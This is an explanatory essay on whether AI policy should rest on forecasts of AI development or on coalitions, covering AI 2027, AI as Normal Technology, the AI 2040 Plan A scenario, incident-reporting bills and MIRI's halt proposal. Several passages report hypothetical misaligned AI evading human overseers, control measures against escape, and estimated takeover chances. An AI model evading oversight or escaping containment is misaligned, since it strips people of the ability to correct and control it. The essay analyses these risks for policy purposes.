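# Models of AI Development and Coalitions as Grounds for AI Policy

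## What does it mean to base an AI policy on a model, or on a coalition?

AI policy consists of the laws, regulations, public spending and international agreements through which governments try to shape how companies build artificial intelligence and how people use it. Much of it concerns events that have not happened yet, which makes it hard to justify. A food-safety agency can count poisonings, but a legislator deciding whether companies should need a licence to train the most powerful AI systems must rely on a view of what those systems will do in two or twenty years, and well-informed people disagree widely about that.

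People who recommend AI policies deal with this in two ways. Some start from a *world model*, an explicit set of claims about how AI capabilities, companies and governments will develop and affect one another, and work out from it what governments should do. (Engineers use the same phrase for something else, AI systems that simulate physical environments.) Others start from a *coalition*, the groups that back the same policy, whether or not they share reasons for it. Bloomberg Government, in *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*, reported that the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the nonprofit Mental Health America had both endorsed a federal bill on AI transparency. The two groups probably don't picture the future of AI in the same way, but they can still endorse the same bill.

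### Two accounts of where AI is going

Two world models, both published in April 2025, come up repeatedly in this debate. The journalist Derek Thompson presents the wider argument about AI as a contest between the views they represent.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* is a scenario, meaning a dated, step-by-step story of one possible future. It was written by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, the researchers Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander. In the story, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds AI systems mainly to speed up AI research. By early 2026 they make its algorithmic progress 50 percent faster, and a successor triples the pace. During 2027 the systems go from mostly doing a research engineer's job to *superintelligence*, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. This runaway growth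 is usually called an *intelligence explosion*. A Chinese rival follows close behind, and OpenBrain's staff cannot check whether the systems are *misaligned*, meaning that they pursue goals other than those training was intended to give them. *AI 2027* has two endings, a slowdown and a race, and recommends neither, as its aim was predictive accuracy. Its writers considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median dates were later. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that vague claims are more likely to come true, but that a detailed story supplies specific hypotheses even when any one of them is improbable.

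The other account is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word does not imply that AI is unimportant. They distinguish the invention of better AI methods, the development of products, and their adoption by people and firms, each of which has its own speed limit. Factories got little from electric power for nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station, because owners had to redesign their buildings around production lines and then train and organise workers differently. Surveys found that 40 percent of US adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but most used it rarely, and it accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of working hours. Narayanan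 and Kapoor therefore expect transformative effects to take decades. They also expect people to keep control through auditing, monitoring and limits on what AI systems can access. Their main worry is that people and companies will use AI for their own ends and increase inequality, surveillance and the concentration of power. They favour policies that build resilience, the capacity to absorb shocks and limit the damage.

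This second account is compatible with fast progress in the laboratory. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that a sudden breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of their thesis, since they predict gradual effects even if capabilities advance quickly. That makes the thesis hard to test from benchmark results. They do concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems come to improve their own successors without much human help.

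Later that year both teams signed a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, and found that they largely agreed about the next few years. They thought AI that can do virtually everything top humans do would probably not arrive before 2029. The AI 2027 team has since abandoned that view. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that the company Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration due to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their views much less. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, from May 2026, sets out the costs of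 drastic government measures. An August essay, included in their list *At a glance* and written before METR's estimate, argues that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research.

### What goes into a world model

An argument from a world model to a policy requires claims about how capabilities will develop, what harm to expect from them, and what the proposed intervention would change, along with a set of values for weighing the costs. Dates are therefore only part of the disagreement, and two people can agree on most of these elements and still want opposite laws.

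Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, disagreed with AI safety advocates about the inference from capabilities to harm. In *The Four Fault Lines in AI Policy*, Rinehart (2024) described about a dozen conversations with them. Most had definite dates for human-level AI, and they tended to assume that a short gap between human-level AI and superintelligence meant a high risk of doom. Rinehart thought the high risk needed a separate argument. Safety advocates are not the only people who expect fast progress. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) forecasts that the leading American laboratories will soon employ effective workforces of hundreds of thousands, most of them AI systems.

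People disagree just as sharply about interventions. *Nonproliferation* policy limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI, for instance through licences or a ban on releasing models for anyone to download. It would appeal to someone who expects superintelligence, because a government can watch a handful of companies. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to make things worse, because fewer suppliers would concentrate power and a flaw in one widely used model would reach every product built on it.

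A model comes with values as well as claims about how the world will develop, and people often fail to notice the values. For example, Rinehart wrote that if advanced AI reduces mortality, society should be willing to bear even large existential risks. No forecast could settle whether he is right.

A numerical example shows how much each part matters. Suppose a licensing rule does 2 units of harm and halves a 10 percent chance of a disaster that would do 100. It prevents an expected 5 units of harm, for a net benefit of 3. If the rule only lowers the chance to 9 percent, it prevents an expected 1 unit, for a net loss of 1, even though the forecast of AI hasn't changed. And someone who accepts that the rule halves the danger, but counts the restriction on people's freedom as 6 units of harm, will reject it while agreeing with every factual claim. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can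 fill in such numbers for AI, because there is no record of similar events to count and no precise model like a poker player's. They may well be right, but an argument for a policy still has the same four parts when its advocate never writes down a probability.

### Whether a policy works, whether it is legitimate and whether it can pass

A world model is mainly useful for arguing that a policy would be *effective*, meaning that it would reduce the harm in question. It doesn't settle whether the policy is *legitimate*, meaning that a government may rightly impose it on people who reject the reasoning behind it, or *feasible*, meaning that a legislature would pass it, courts would uphold it and officials could enforce it. Advocates often confuse the three, but a policy that is effective on paper does little good if a court strikes it down. Rinehart complained that only one of the people he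 met knew about the problems that the First Amendment's protection of free speech might pose for AI regulation.

Building a coalition can serve legitimacy or feasibility, and the two call for different coalitions.

Narayanan and Kapoor's concern about legitimacy rests on the liberal democratic principle that the state should not restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is the fight over California's 2024 AI safety bill, SB 1047. Some opponents were companies protecting their interests. Many others were scholars and advocates of technological progress who, in Narayanan and Kapoor's experience, objected because the government seemed to be overstepping its authority by acting on premises they did not share. On this view, a government's right to act depends partly on having a broad coalition. More evidence that the bill would have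 worked if those premises were true would not have answered the objection. A defender of the bill needs a different answer, perhaps that inaction also imposes on people, since those who find the danger credible have to live with a risk they never accepted.

If someone wants a coalition in order to pass a bill, different people matter. A company that can spend enough to defeat the bill matters a great deal, even if it objects only to losing profit, while a few philosophers with a principled complaint and no votes hardly matter. The dispute with the model-builder also changes, becoming one about what the bill lost on its way to a majority, which one can study by comparing drafts. In either case, agreement does not show that the policy would reduce harm.

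### One measure, two justifications

Mandatory incident reporting helps illustrate this. Airlines and makers of medical devices already have to report incidents, and several proposals in Congress would require the same for AI. The simplest is the AI Incident Reporting Act, which Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced on 25 June 2026. According to a summary by the bill tracker PolicyRisk, developers of designated high-capability models would have to report specified dangerous behaviours and security failures to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days. Fines would run up to $2 million per violation, and each further day would count as a separate offence. The bill went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to LegiScan, another tracker.

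In AI 2027's world model, the most capable systems do AI research inside the company that built them months before customers see anything comparable. A misaligned system might evade its overseers there, or a foreign government might steal it, and nobody outside would know. On this model, a duty to report would warn officials while they could still act, and the burden of reporting would be tiny next to the harm. Moran's office gave a similar reason when it announced the bill, citing AI systems capable of evading human oversight and accelerating their own development.

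The model is also relevant to the deadline. If AI has tripled the pace of research, a company makes three weeks of ordinary progress in the seven days before its report is due. If the speed-up is fiftyfold, as in the later stages of the AI 2027 story, the company makes nearly a year of ordinary progress in that time.

In December 2025, Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* reported that the Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, wanted a national database of AI incidents, and that the Center for Data Innovation, the Federation of American Scientists and Stanford's institute for human-centred AI also supported the idea. All four can support it without that model or a date for superintelligence. The Federation of American Scientists argues that fuller reporting would let policymakers make informed decisions and respond flexibly as the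 technology develops. Narayanan and Kapoor list adverse-event reporting among the measures that would help whatever AI's future turns out to be. They complain that existing incident databases draw on news stories, so people learn only about the failures that journalists happened to cover.

So the same duty to report can rest on a forecast of runaway AI research or on the support of groups that have not agreed on any forecast. Legal theorists call the second arrangement an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on a rule but disagree about the theory behind it. Moran also had a tactical reason for proposing a separate reporting bill. PYMNTS, citing Reuters, reported that he thought it could win support from both parties and move faster than a broad AI law that included the same duty.

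The disagreement returns when someone has to draft the details. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, traces the deadline for companies to report incidents from 15 days in an early draft of the Great American AI Act to 72 hours in the later FRONTIER Act. Fifteen days is soon enough for an agency that wants good accident statistics, but too late for someone who expects an intelligence explosion. Proposals also differ on secrecy. In their joint statement, Lifland and colleagues, including Narayanan and Kapoor, wanted information about safety incidents to reach the public quickly, while Moran's bill would protect the reports from public disclosure. People who say they support incident reporting may therefore support different laws.

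### Few people hold either position in its pure form

The AI Futures Project comes close to a pure model-first method, and its 2026 scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, is explicitly a recommendation. Yet its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* warns against anchoring on one story and calls for policies that would also work in many other plausible worlds. Narayanan and Kapoor are the best-known advocates of policies that people with different beliefs can accept. But they also have a definite world model and draw strong conclusions from it, including their rejection of nonproliferation. They cautiously recommend some measures that they admit could make a superintelligence harder to control.

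Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute come closer to basing policy on a model alone. The website for their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls for a globally coordinated halt in the race to superintelligence. Even so, they say policymakers will need help from people who know about chips, data centres and the monitoring of foreign governments, which is a coalition of a sort. *The current bottleneck is political will*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further in one respect, arguing that there will be no governance at all until decision-makers agree on the problem. Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, sees a weakness in the advocacy itself. Leicht's *The Flood* describes AI safety policy in Washington as the work of a handful of organisations, most of which follow the same narrow tactical thinking.

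Combining the two methods is easier than combining the two forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor warned in their newsletter that mixing beliefs from AI 2027 with beliefs from their own essay risks producing a self-contradictory picture. They are more hopeful about policies that each side can support for its own reasons, though they expect even the easy ones to be a huge challenge in practice. They wrote that if governments cannot manage those, there is little hope for the far more radical measures that people worried about imminent superintelligence want.

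## How is a policy derived from a model of AI development?

Radical measures such as a treaty to slow AI down usually come at the end of a chain of reasoning that begins with a forecast. No textbook sets out the method, but in practice it goes roughly like this:

1. Describe what AI companies and governments will do, year by year, if nobody changes course.
2. Find the point where the story goes wrong, and the cause.
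3. Propose something that would remove the cause or delay it.
4. Ask how every company and government involved would respond, including how it would try to cheat.
5. Revise the proposal, and sometimes the earlier years of the story, until those responses no longer defeat it.
6. List the premises on which the result depends.

People often leave out the list of premises, even though a reader who rejects one premise could use the list to work out what policy would follow from a different one.

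### Testing a proposal by writing it out

The AI Futures Project calls its version of this *scenario scrutiny*. It explained the idea in October 2025, while writing the scenario that became *AI 2040*. An advocate of a proposal tries to write a plausible story in which the proposal makes the world better. The team thinks many proposals for handling human-level AI fail this test. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that this applies especially to ambitious visions for handling AI in general, and less to the text of a particular bill.

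Sometimes the writer discovers that the proposal has hardly any content. "Democratic, multinational development" of human-level AI sounds good, but to write a story about it, the writer has to specify which countries decide what, and many people who use the phrase have no answer. The team calls such phrases applause lights. In other cases, the writer discovers that an analogy doesn't hold. Earlier waves of automation left plenty of other work for people, so governments could reasonably offer retraining. But if AI can do all knowledge work and then solves robotics, it can also do the jobs people are being retrained for.

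Other proposals don't say what should happen after their goal is reached. Many American strategies aim to beat China to human-level AI, and the pseudonymous writer Gwern asks what America would do next. Suppose America wins by a year, and China declares a national emergency and starts catching up. America could spend that year sabotaging Chinese laboratories, threatening air strikes, selling China a licence or just enjoying the economic growth. Advocates of winning the race who can't say which of these they have in mind haven't explained what winning is meant to achieve.

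A subtler fault is that someone in the story acts against their own interests for no stated reason. A country that would rather race may sign a treaty, but it will probably look for ways out. The team therefore checks whether the world in the story is in equilibrium, a game theory term meaning that each actor has already done whatever serves it best, given what the others are doing. It also runs a tabletop exercise in which people play companies and governments and follow their incentives, which tends to produce stories that pass this test. One reader objected in the comments that governments often act on ego or whim, citing Donald Trump's tariffs. The team does allow irrational actors if the writer explains their behavior. That seems fair, though it means a plan must also hold up against opponents who act irrationally.

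In one example, the team considers how a liability law, which makes developers pay for the harm their AI systems cause, would work at a late point in the *AI 2027* story. OpenBrain's system Agent-4, which may be misaligned, has made research 50 times as fast, and OpenBrain's Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind. OpenBrain may lose control of Agent-4 if it carries on, but shutting the system down would give DeepCent the lead. The law may have prevented some risky product releases in earlier years, but it does little now, because a company that expects either to win the race or to lose control of its own AI has little reason to fear a lawsuit.

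This weakens the case for liability less than it seems to, and the team accepts two replies. Someone who mainly worries about criminals misusing AI may expect courts to still work after the harm, in which case the threat of paying damages could make developers more careful. Someone else may recommend liability as one part of a package, without intending it to stop a race. For partial measures like that, the team suggests starting with the future one ordinarily expects, adding the measure, and asking how much that future would have to change before the measure makes a difference. The team mainly objects to people who do have a race and misalignment in mind and still recommend liability.

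The method also changed the team's own plan. The team wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had AI that could out-program the best human coders. They then noticed that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology for checking what happens inside the other side's data centres, and that much of this technology didn't exist. So they added a crash programme to develop it, an "Operation Warp Speed for Verification", earlier in the story.

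Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of *AI 2040*, estimates in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that verification technology would take one or two years to get ready. A deal in 2029 therefore requires serious work by 2027 or 2028, long before any president has decided to negotiate. Fist, Khan and colleagues are not certain that the benefits of slowing AI research outweigh the downsides, but in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* they also want government to accelerate verification technology, so that slowing down is an option.

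The team admits four drawbacks to working this way. Readers fixate on details, because a story can't easily show which parts its writers are sure of or which ones the argument needs. The team notes that it would be awkward to write that the United States nationalises AI "with 38% probability". A scenario also takes a busy official much longer to read than a list of principles. Writers can become more confident just because they have been concrete, even if they skipped over the parts that confused them. Above all, they can anchor on a single story, since people tend to judge an event more likely once they have imagined it in detail. The team's remedies include footnotes, outside reviewers, a short summary of the main ideas, and more scenarios with different starting points.

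A policy can pass the test and still be bad. The team compares the test to a construction contract, where a client can reasonably require a blueprint and a cost estimate from every bidder without promising any of them the job. As the team describes it, the test requires only one plausible story in which the policy helps, and the same policy might backfire in nine others. But if even a policy's advocates can't write one such story, they should probably reconsider the policy.

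### The forecast behind Plan A

The fullest use of the method so far is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published on 9 July 2026. In its scenario, companies build superintelligence around 2030 if governments don't intervene. Under Plan A, the recommended plan, governments delay it until 2040. *AI 2040* assumes that America makes good decisions, while every other country follows its own interests and cheats when that benefits it. Dave Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a stress test cannot assume the political change on which the policy depends. Kokotajlo said in Semafor's *View* that the goal was careful analysis rather than persuasion.

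The derivation starts with the scenario's forecast of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating research to far surpassing people. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide from a Japanese AI consultancy, gives the figures for a world in which the companies race. In early 2030, AI takes over coding, and research on AI software goes five times as fast as in 2026. That multiple rises to 25 by the middle of the year, to 250 and then 2,000 late in the year, and to 10,000 in early 2031, when superintelligence arrives. At a multiple of 250, one day of research produces about eight months of progress at the 2026 pace.

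In the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo said that companies racing to develop AI would more likely than not lose control of their systems, because progress would be too fast, the systems too unfamiliar and their work too complex for people to understand. Thomas Larsen, who led the project, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the plan would spread the same development over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

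The forecast also includes the claim that AI progress depends heavily on compute, the processing power used to train AI and run experiments. If that is right, a government that controls the chips can control the pace of progress. A critic who commented on the launch post thinks researchers will probably find an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. The critic therefore wants to restrict the publication of AI research, which is nearly the opposite of what Plan A recommends. A defender of the plan, replying to a similar worry on LessWrong under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, argued that radical improvements that work with far less compute than the leading companies use have been rare. The historical record supports the defender, but it covers research by humans, while the scenario is about research by AI.

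### From each premise to a measure

*The race leads to the deal with China.* If the danger is a year of runaway automated research, America could in principle slow down only its own companies. In the scenario, analysts keep telling the president that China would then carry on and gain a dangerous advantage, so the president proposes that both countries slow down together.

This works only if China agrees. Alexander gives two reasons why it might. Its leaders also worry that AI is moving too fast, and China is behind, so it would gain from an enforced tie. The second reason weakens as China catches up. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (2026), an opinion column on the September meeting between the two presidents, reports that Xi Jinping did not agree to slow AI. It argues that China is narrowing the gap in models and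 adding electricity supply much faster than America, so a slowdown would limit China just as its advantages begin to matter. The summit is only a weak test, because the deal in the scenario comes after several frightening AI incidents and when Washington wants one, whereas Donald Trump didn't want a slowdown either. But anyone who relies on the enforced-tie argument should check how far behind China currently is.

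The team has since tied the deal less closely to the race. According to Hamamoto, the team wrote in August that it may be better to start with domestic regulation and extend it to other countries later. The team argued that slowing American companies would also slow China, because Chinese developers would have less capable American models to copy and fewer leaked algorithms to use.

*Distrust leads to chip tracking and audited data centres.* Neither government will trust the other's claims, so each needs to verify what the other is doing. They can do this by tracking chips. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, and both governments can order those firms to sell only to licensed customers and let inspectors watch. Most existing chips are in huge data centres that are hard to hide, and inspectors can trace many of the rest through sales records.

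In the scenario, this begins crudely, with companies declaring their large purchases, starting with anyone who has bought the equivalent of more than 10,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip used as the unit of compute). Within a year, the governments have accounted for the holdings of every company with more than 0.001 percent of the world's compute. Meanwhile, all new training stops, and each side fits the other's data centres with devices that show whether the centres are only running existing models. Later, the chips go into licensed data centres that both countries can audit. Most of these measures are needed only because the two governments don't trust each other.

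*Hidden chips and a decaying treaty limit the slowdown.* The writers think the treaty would fail before fifty years had passed, although someone who fears superintelligence might want to wait that long. Alexander says they expect to locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, leaving 1.5 percent hidden. (Hamamoto notes that the scenario's main text gives a different figure, no more than about 1 percent.) The writers assume that a cheating government would use every hidden chip for a secret military programme, and calculate that it would still need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion. On these numbers, a slowdown is fairly safe for about ten years but not for fifty.

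The result is sensitive to the hidden share. For a different calculation, the writers estimate that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If that estimate also applies here, a hidden share of 15 percent would shorten ten years to two.

Treaties also break down over time. Alexander cites the START and New START nuclear weapons agreements between Russia and America, which lasted a few decades until the arrangement lapsed in 2026, and the Iran nuclear deal, which barely lasted two years. Friedman reports that the scenario's own analysis gives the AI agreement a roughly 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, and once a university's computers are enough to train a dangerous system, inspectors can no longer hope to find every project. The aim is therefore to finish whatever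 the deal is for within a decade or two, going as fast as possible without compromising on safety.

*Fear of bad regulation leads to open research.* A slowdown is only useful if officials can tell which projects are safe enough to go ahead. The team's *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* names poor decisions by governments and companies as the most worrying way the plan could fail. At present, the technical experts with access to the latest evidence work for the companies that officials are trying to regulate. The team therefore proposes "total research transparency", under which companies would publish nearly all their algorithms, experiments and training runs. The trained models would stay inside guarded data centres, because a stolen model would help criminals and secret projects.

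However, published algorithms also help secret projects. The team guesses that about 67 percent of algorithmic progress would leak under full openness. That would fall to 47 percent if researchers worked inside a security boundary and released only edited reports, and to 14 percent if governments kept researchers and auditors on site and allowed no information out. The team members say they aren't security experts and that these guesses are rough. They choose openness because they worry more about poor regulation than about secret projects. Someone with the opposite ranking would use the same numbers to recommend sealed laboratories.

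Openness also appeals to them because it weakens the race. AI systems currently write out much of their reasoning in words that people can monitor. A system that reasons in a form nobody can read might give a company an advantage, so each company has a motive to develop one before a rival does. If a company had to publish the result immediately, it would give up the safety benefit of readable reasoning for an advantage that its competitors would share.

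*Concern about leaks leads the plan to favour growth through chips, and then to include a deterrent.* Nobody can recall an algorithm once it is published, but a government can switch off a data centre. The plan therefore steers companies towards improving AI mainly by using more chips, and tries to slow the discovery of better algorithms.

This solves one problem, but a deal that later broke down would be much more dangerous than no deal at all. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson calculates that the world's stock of compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Using an estimate that ten times the compute means five times the speed, an intelligence explosion would run 25 times as fast in 2033 as it would have without the plan, and about 600 times as fast in 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year would then take two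 weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

The proposed policy is *mutually assured compute destruction*. America would build its data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, so that each country could quickly destroy the other's. The chips would also stop working unless the rival government kept sending them coded permission. A country that cheated would therefore lose the compute it was using to cheat.

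Davidson doubts that anyone would carry out the threat. If America cheated and China destroyed its data centres, China would lose its own in return, at enormous cost, and still might not win the race. Each government would have to remain convinced, through changes of leadership, that a fast intelligence explosion was worse than wrecking much of its own economy. Davidson is sympathetic to Plan A overall but would begin the other way round, by freezing the number of chips and letting software improve slowly. If that went badly, governments could build more chips later, whereas they would be very reluctant to destroy chips they already had. However, making AI more capable through software is probably less safe, since it may mean giving up readable reasoning early. Both versions start from the same fear of runaway research but make different assumptions about whether a government would carry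 out its threat.

*Partly reliable alignment leads to a second pause.* In the scenario, companies are allowed to build AI up to the level of the best human experts between 2030 and 2035, and then they stop. The scenario assumes that today's alignment methods might more or less work at that level, but it doesn't rely on them. Its case for safety rests on *control*, which means keeping the systems in data centres they couldn't escape from even if they tried, with AI from rival companies watching them and people checking anything suspicious. Nobody expects these measures to contain a superintelligence, so people spend the years after 2035 using expert-level AI to work on alignment, and go further only when they are confident in the results.

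### What the plan takes for granted

*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (thezvi, 2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, collects responses to the scenario from dozens of readers. Andy Masley, who reviewed the scenario before it came out, listed four assumptions behind it: AI progress is extremely rapid, alignment is currently very difficult, AI can replace people throughout the economy, and the world governs itself well. Masley had no firm view on any of them but was surprised at how hard it was to find holes in the conclusions once he granted the assumptions. Mowshowitz expects superintelligence soon, but says that anyone who doesn't should oppose Plan A and anything like it. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who doubts that superintelligence would be close to all-powerful, found the whole scenario so implausible that it was difficult to know where to begin.

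In the scenario, the deal is scheduled for 2029 because AI automates research in 2030. Its own writers have already moved away from that premise, and the November forecast by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues points to 2027. If the forecast is right, negotiations on the scenario's schedule would start about two years after the automation that the deal should precede. The reasoning might still hold, but someone would have to work out again which measures a government could put in place in months. The August proposals for domestic regulation look like a start on that. They include a temporary pause on improving the most capable models, and a rule that companies may automate AI research only with older models, for instance ones that finished training at least nine months earlier.

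### Plans B, C, D and S

The scenario branches in 2029, and the writers compare Plan A with America's other options at that point. Eli Lifland's estimates, as Hamamoto reports them, assume each plan begins in early 2029. Takeoff here means the time from AI that automates coding to AI capable of seizing control.

| Plan | What happens | Takeoff | Chance of avoiding takeover by misaligned AI | Chance of a great future |
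|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, verified slowdown | America and China slow down together, check each other and open up research | About 6 years | 72% | 42% |
| B, sabotage | America sabotages China's AI programme and spends the longer lead on safety | About 2 to 3 years | 50% | 25% |
| C, burn the lead | The leading company spends some of its lead on safety | About 1.1 years | 40% | 20% |
| D, race | Companies go at nearly full speed and give safety at least 1% of resources | About 1 year | 25% | 10% |
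| S, shutdown | Governments halt frontier development for at least a few years | No estimate | No estimate | No estimate |

Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers but is confident that A is substantially better than B, C and D.

Plan B is to stay in the race and try to win it by a wider margin. The writers have mixed feelings about it because it might gain more time than Plan C but would risk war. They also fear that a government would carry out the plan's sabotage and then not slow down. Plan C gains a few months, which they think is too little time for small, hurried safety teams. A variant, C+, adds domestic regulation and gains slightly more. The writers expect Plan D by default. They object to it because the companies would probably lose control, whoever did control a superintelligence could become a dictator, and other countries might go to war to prevent that.

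The people who signed this recommendation work from a single scenario but disagree widely about the danger, so they can support it for different reasons. Under Plan C, Larsen and Kokotajlo put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at roughly 70 percent, Lifland and Dean at about half, Brendan Halstead at about a third and Ryan Greenblatt at about 20 percent. Their estimates under Plan A range from 19 to 30 percent. The two sets of numbers come from different parts of the document and may not be strictly comparable. If they are, Plan A more than halves the risk in Kokotajlo's view but barely reduces it in Greenblatt's, so Greenblatt's case for preferring Plan A to Plan C must rest mostly on the dangers of war and concentrated power.

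### How a different view of alignment leads to a halt

Under Plan S, governments would let people keep using existing AI but stop companies from training anything more powerful. It is the alternative to Plan A that the writers take most seriously, and they said in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's launch post that it might even be better. It is much simpler than Plan A, which requires regulators to judge repeatedly whether the next system is safe. Even well-meaning officials could easily get that wrong.

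The writers still prefer Plan A because they expect any deal to break down eventually. If that happens after several years of Plan A, expert-level AI will at least have done a lot of alignment research. Lifland estimates that Plan A would allow for the equivalent of a million years of work by safety researchers, compared with 200 under Plan D. After a shutdown, the race would resume with much less progress on alignment.

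The strength of this argument depends on how long agreements last. Suppose the 48 percent risk over ten years applied equally to a shutdown agreement and stayed constant from decade to decade. The agreement would then have a 52 percent chance of lasting ten years, 27 percent of lasting twenty and 14 percent of lasting thirty. If alignment needs a generation of unaided human work, the agreement would probably end too soon. The real risk might fall as inspectors gain experience or rise as technology improves, and nobody has a good way to tell which.

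Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) agrees with the team on quite a lot and calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future yet, but he rejects the premise that the million years of work would be worth much. In a response that thezvi quotes, Soares predicts that people working with AI on alignment will probably converge on wrong answers. He thinks the honest answer is probably that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and that people are unlikely to listen to it after coming so far. If that is true, expert-level AI brings the world closer to disaster for little benefit, so a halt is better even if it may not last.

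MIRI has drafted the treaty that follows from this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would halt development until people can build superintelligence safely. The agreement would limit the compute used in any training run, track chips to enforce the limit, and prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence. The document includes a full draft text and a series of stages leading up to the agreement, because MIRI doesn't expect governments to sign it immediately.

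Much of MIRI's proposal resembles Plan A, because both groups believe there is a race and mutual distrust. Both want the same two governments to make a deal and count chips. They disagree about research. Plan A would have companies publish their algorithms so that outsiders can check whether training is safe, while MIRI would ban the dangerous work altogether. A halt could also require less intrusive inspection. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* notes that governments could enforce one through declarations and physical visits, without giving each other digital access to the computers.

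Soares doesn't think attempting Plan A would be completely fatal. The attempt might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to a shutdown, if they were unusually competent and lucky and heeded the warning signs.

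## What happens to the policy if the model is wrong?

The main premise on which Soares's halt and Plan A differ is how much expert-level AI would help with alignment research. Other premises could be badly wrong without changing what anyone should do.

Suppose a government can choose one of three policies: sign a treaty that limits compute, make AI companies publish more about their work, or encourage them to release their models for anyone to download. It doesn't know which of two worlds it is in. In the fast world, AI automates AI research within a few years and then improves rapidly. In the slow world, AI spreads over decades, as electricity did. The made-up numbers below show the benefit of each policy compared with doing nothing.

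| Policy | Fast world | Slow world |
|---|---|---|
| Compute treaty | +90 | −30 |
| Transparency rules | +20 | +5 |
| Open release of models | −60 | +20 |

Call the probability of the fast world *p*. To get a policy's expected value, multiply its payoff in each world by the chance of that world and add the results:

- Compute treaty: 90*p* − 30(1 − *p*) = 120*p* − 30
- Transparency rules: 20*p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 15*p* + 5
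- Open release: −60*p* + 20(1 − *p*) = 20 − 80*p*

Open release is best when *p* is below about 0.16, where it and transparency are equally good (20 − 80*p* = 15*p* + 5). Transparency is best from there up to about 0.33, where it and the treaty are equally good (15*p* + 5 = 120*p* − 30). The treaty is best above that.

An error in the model matters when it moves *p* across the threshold between two policies. Someone who believes *p* is 0.9 when the evidence supports only 0.5 has made a big mistake about AI but would recommend the treaty either way, while someone who believes 0.36 when the evidence supports 0.30 has made a small mistake and picks the wrong policy. Even then the loss may be small, because the two policies are about equally good near the threshold. At 0.30, the treaty is worth 6 and transparency 9.5. The large losses come from errors that land far on the wrong side. If *p* is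 really 0.10, a government that believed 0.40 and signed the treaty would lose 18 in expectation, when open release would have gained it 12.

### What the forecasters did when their dates moved

The AI Futures Project has publicly revised the forecasts behind *AI 2027* several times, so we can check whether its advice changed too. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives its forecasters' median dates for AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. When the scenario came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. By November 2025, they had moved to 2030 and 2035. Lifland's change followed early results from a rebuilt forecasting model. According to the project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one, largely because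 the team now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

Then the dates moved back. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought both medians forward by about a year and a half, because coding agents had improved faster than the team expected. In November, Lifland and colleagues put the chance of reaching the same milestone before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. (Their headline date of 2027 is for something less demanding, AI that can replace the best human AI researchers, so nobody should set it directly against the 2030 and 2035 of a year earlier.)

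These are large swings for nineteen months, and the longer record includes larger ones. Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from roughly 2050 to 2030 during 2020, and Lifland's was 2060 in 2021.

The team did not anticipate the latest swing. In August, the most aggressive version of its model, with Kokotajlo's settings, gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be making progress 1.7 times as fast by November, the speed-up the team now infers from METR's investigation of Anthropic. The team has suggested several explanations for the model's failure but hasn't settled on one. Its methods for estimating when AI research will be automated now give dates from February 2027 to the middle of 2028.

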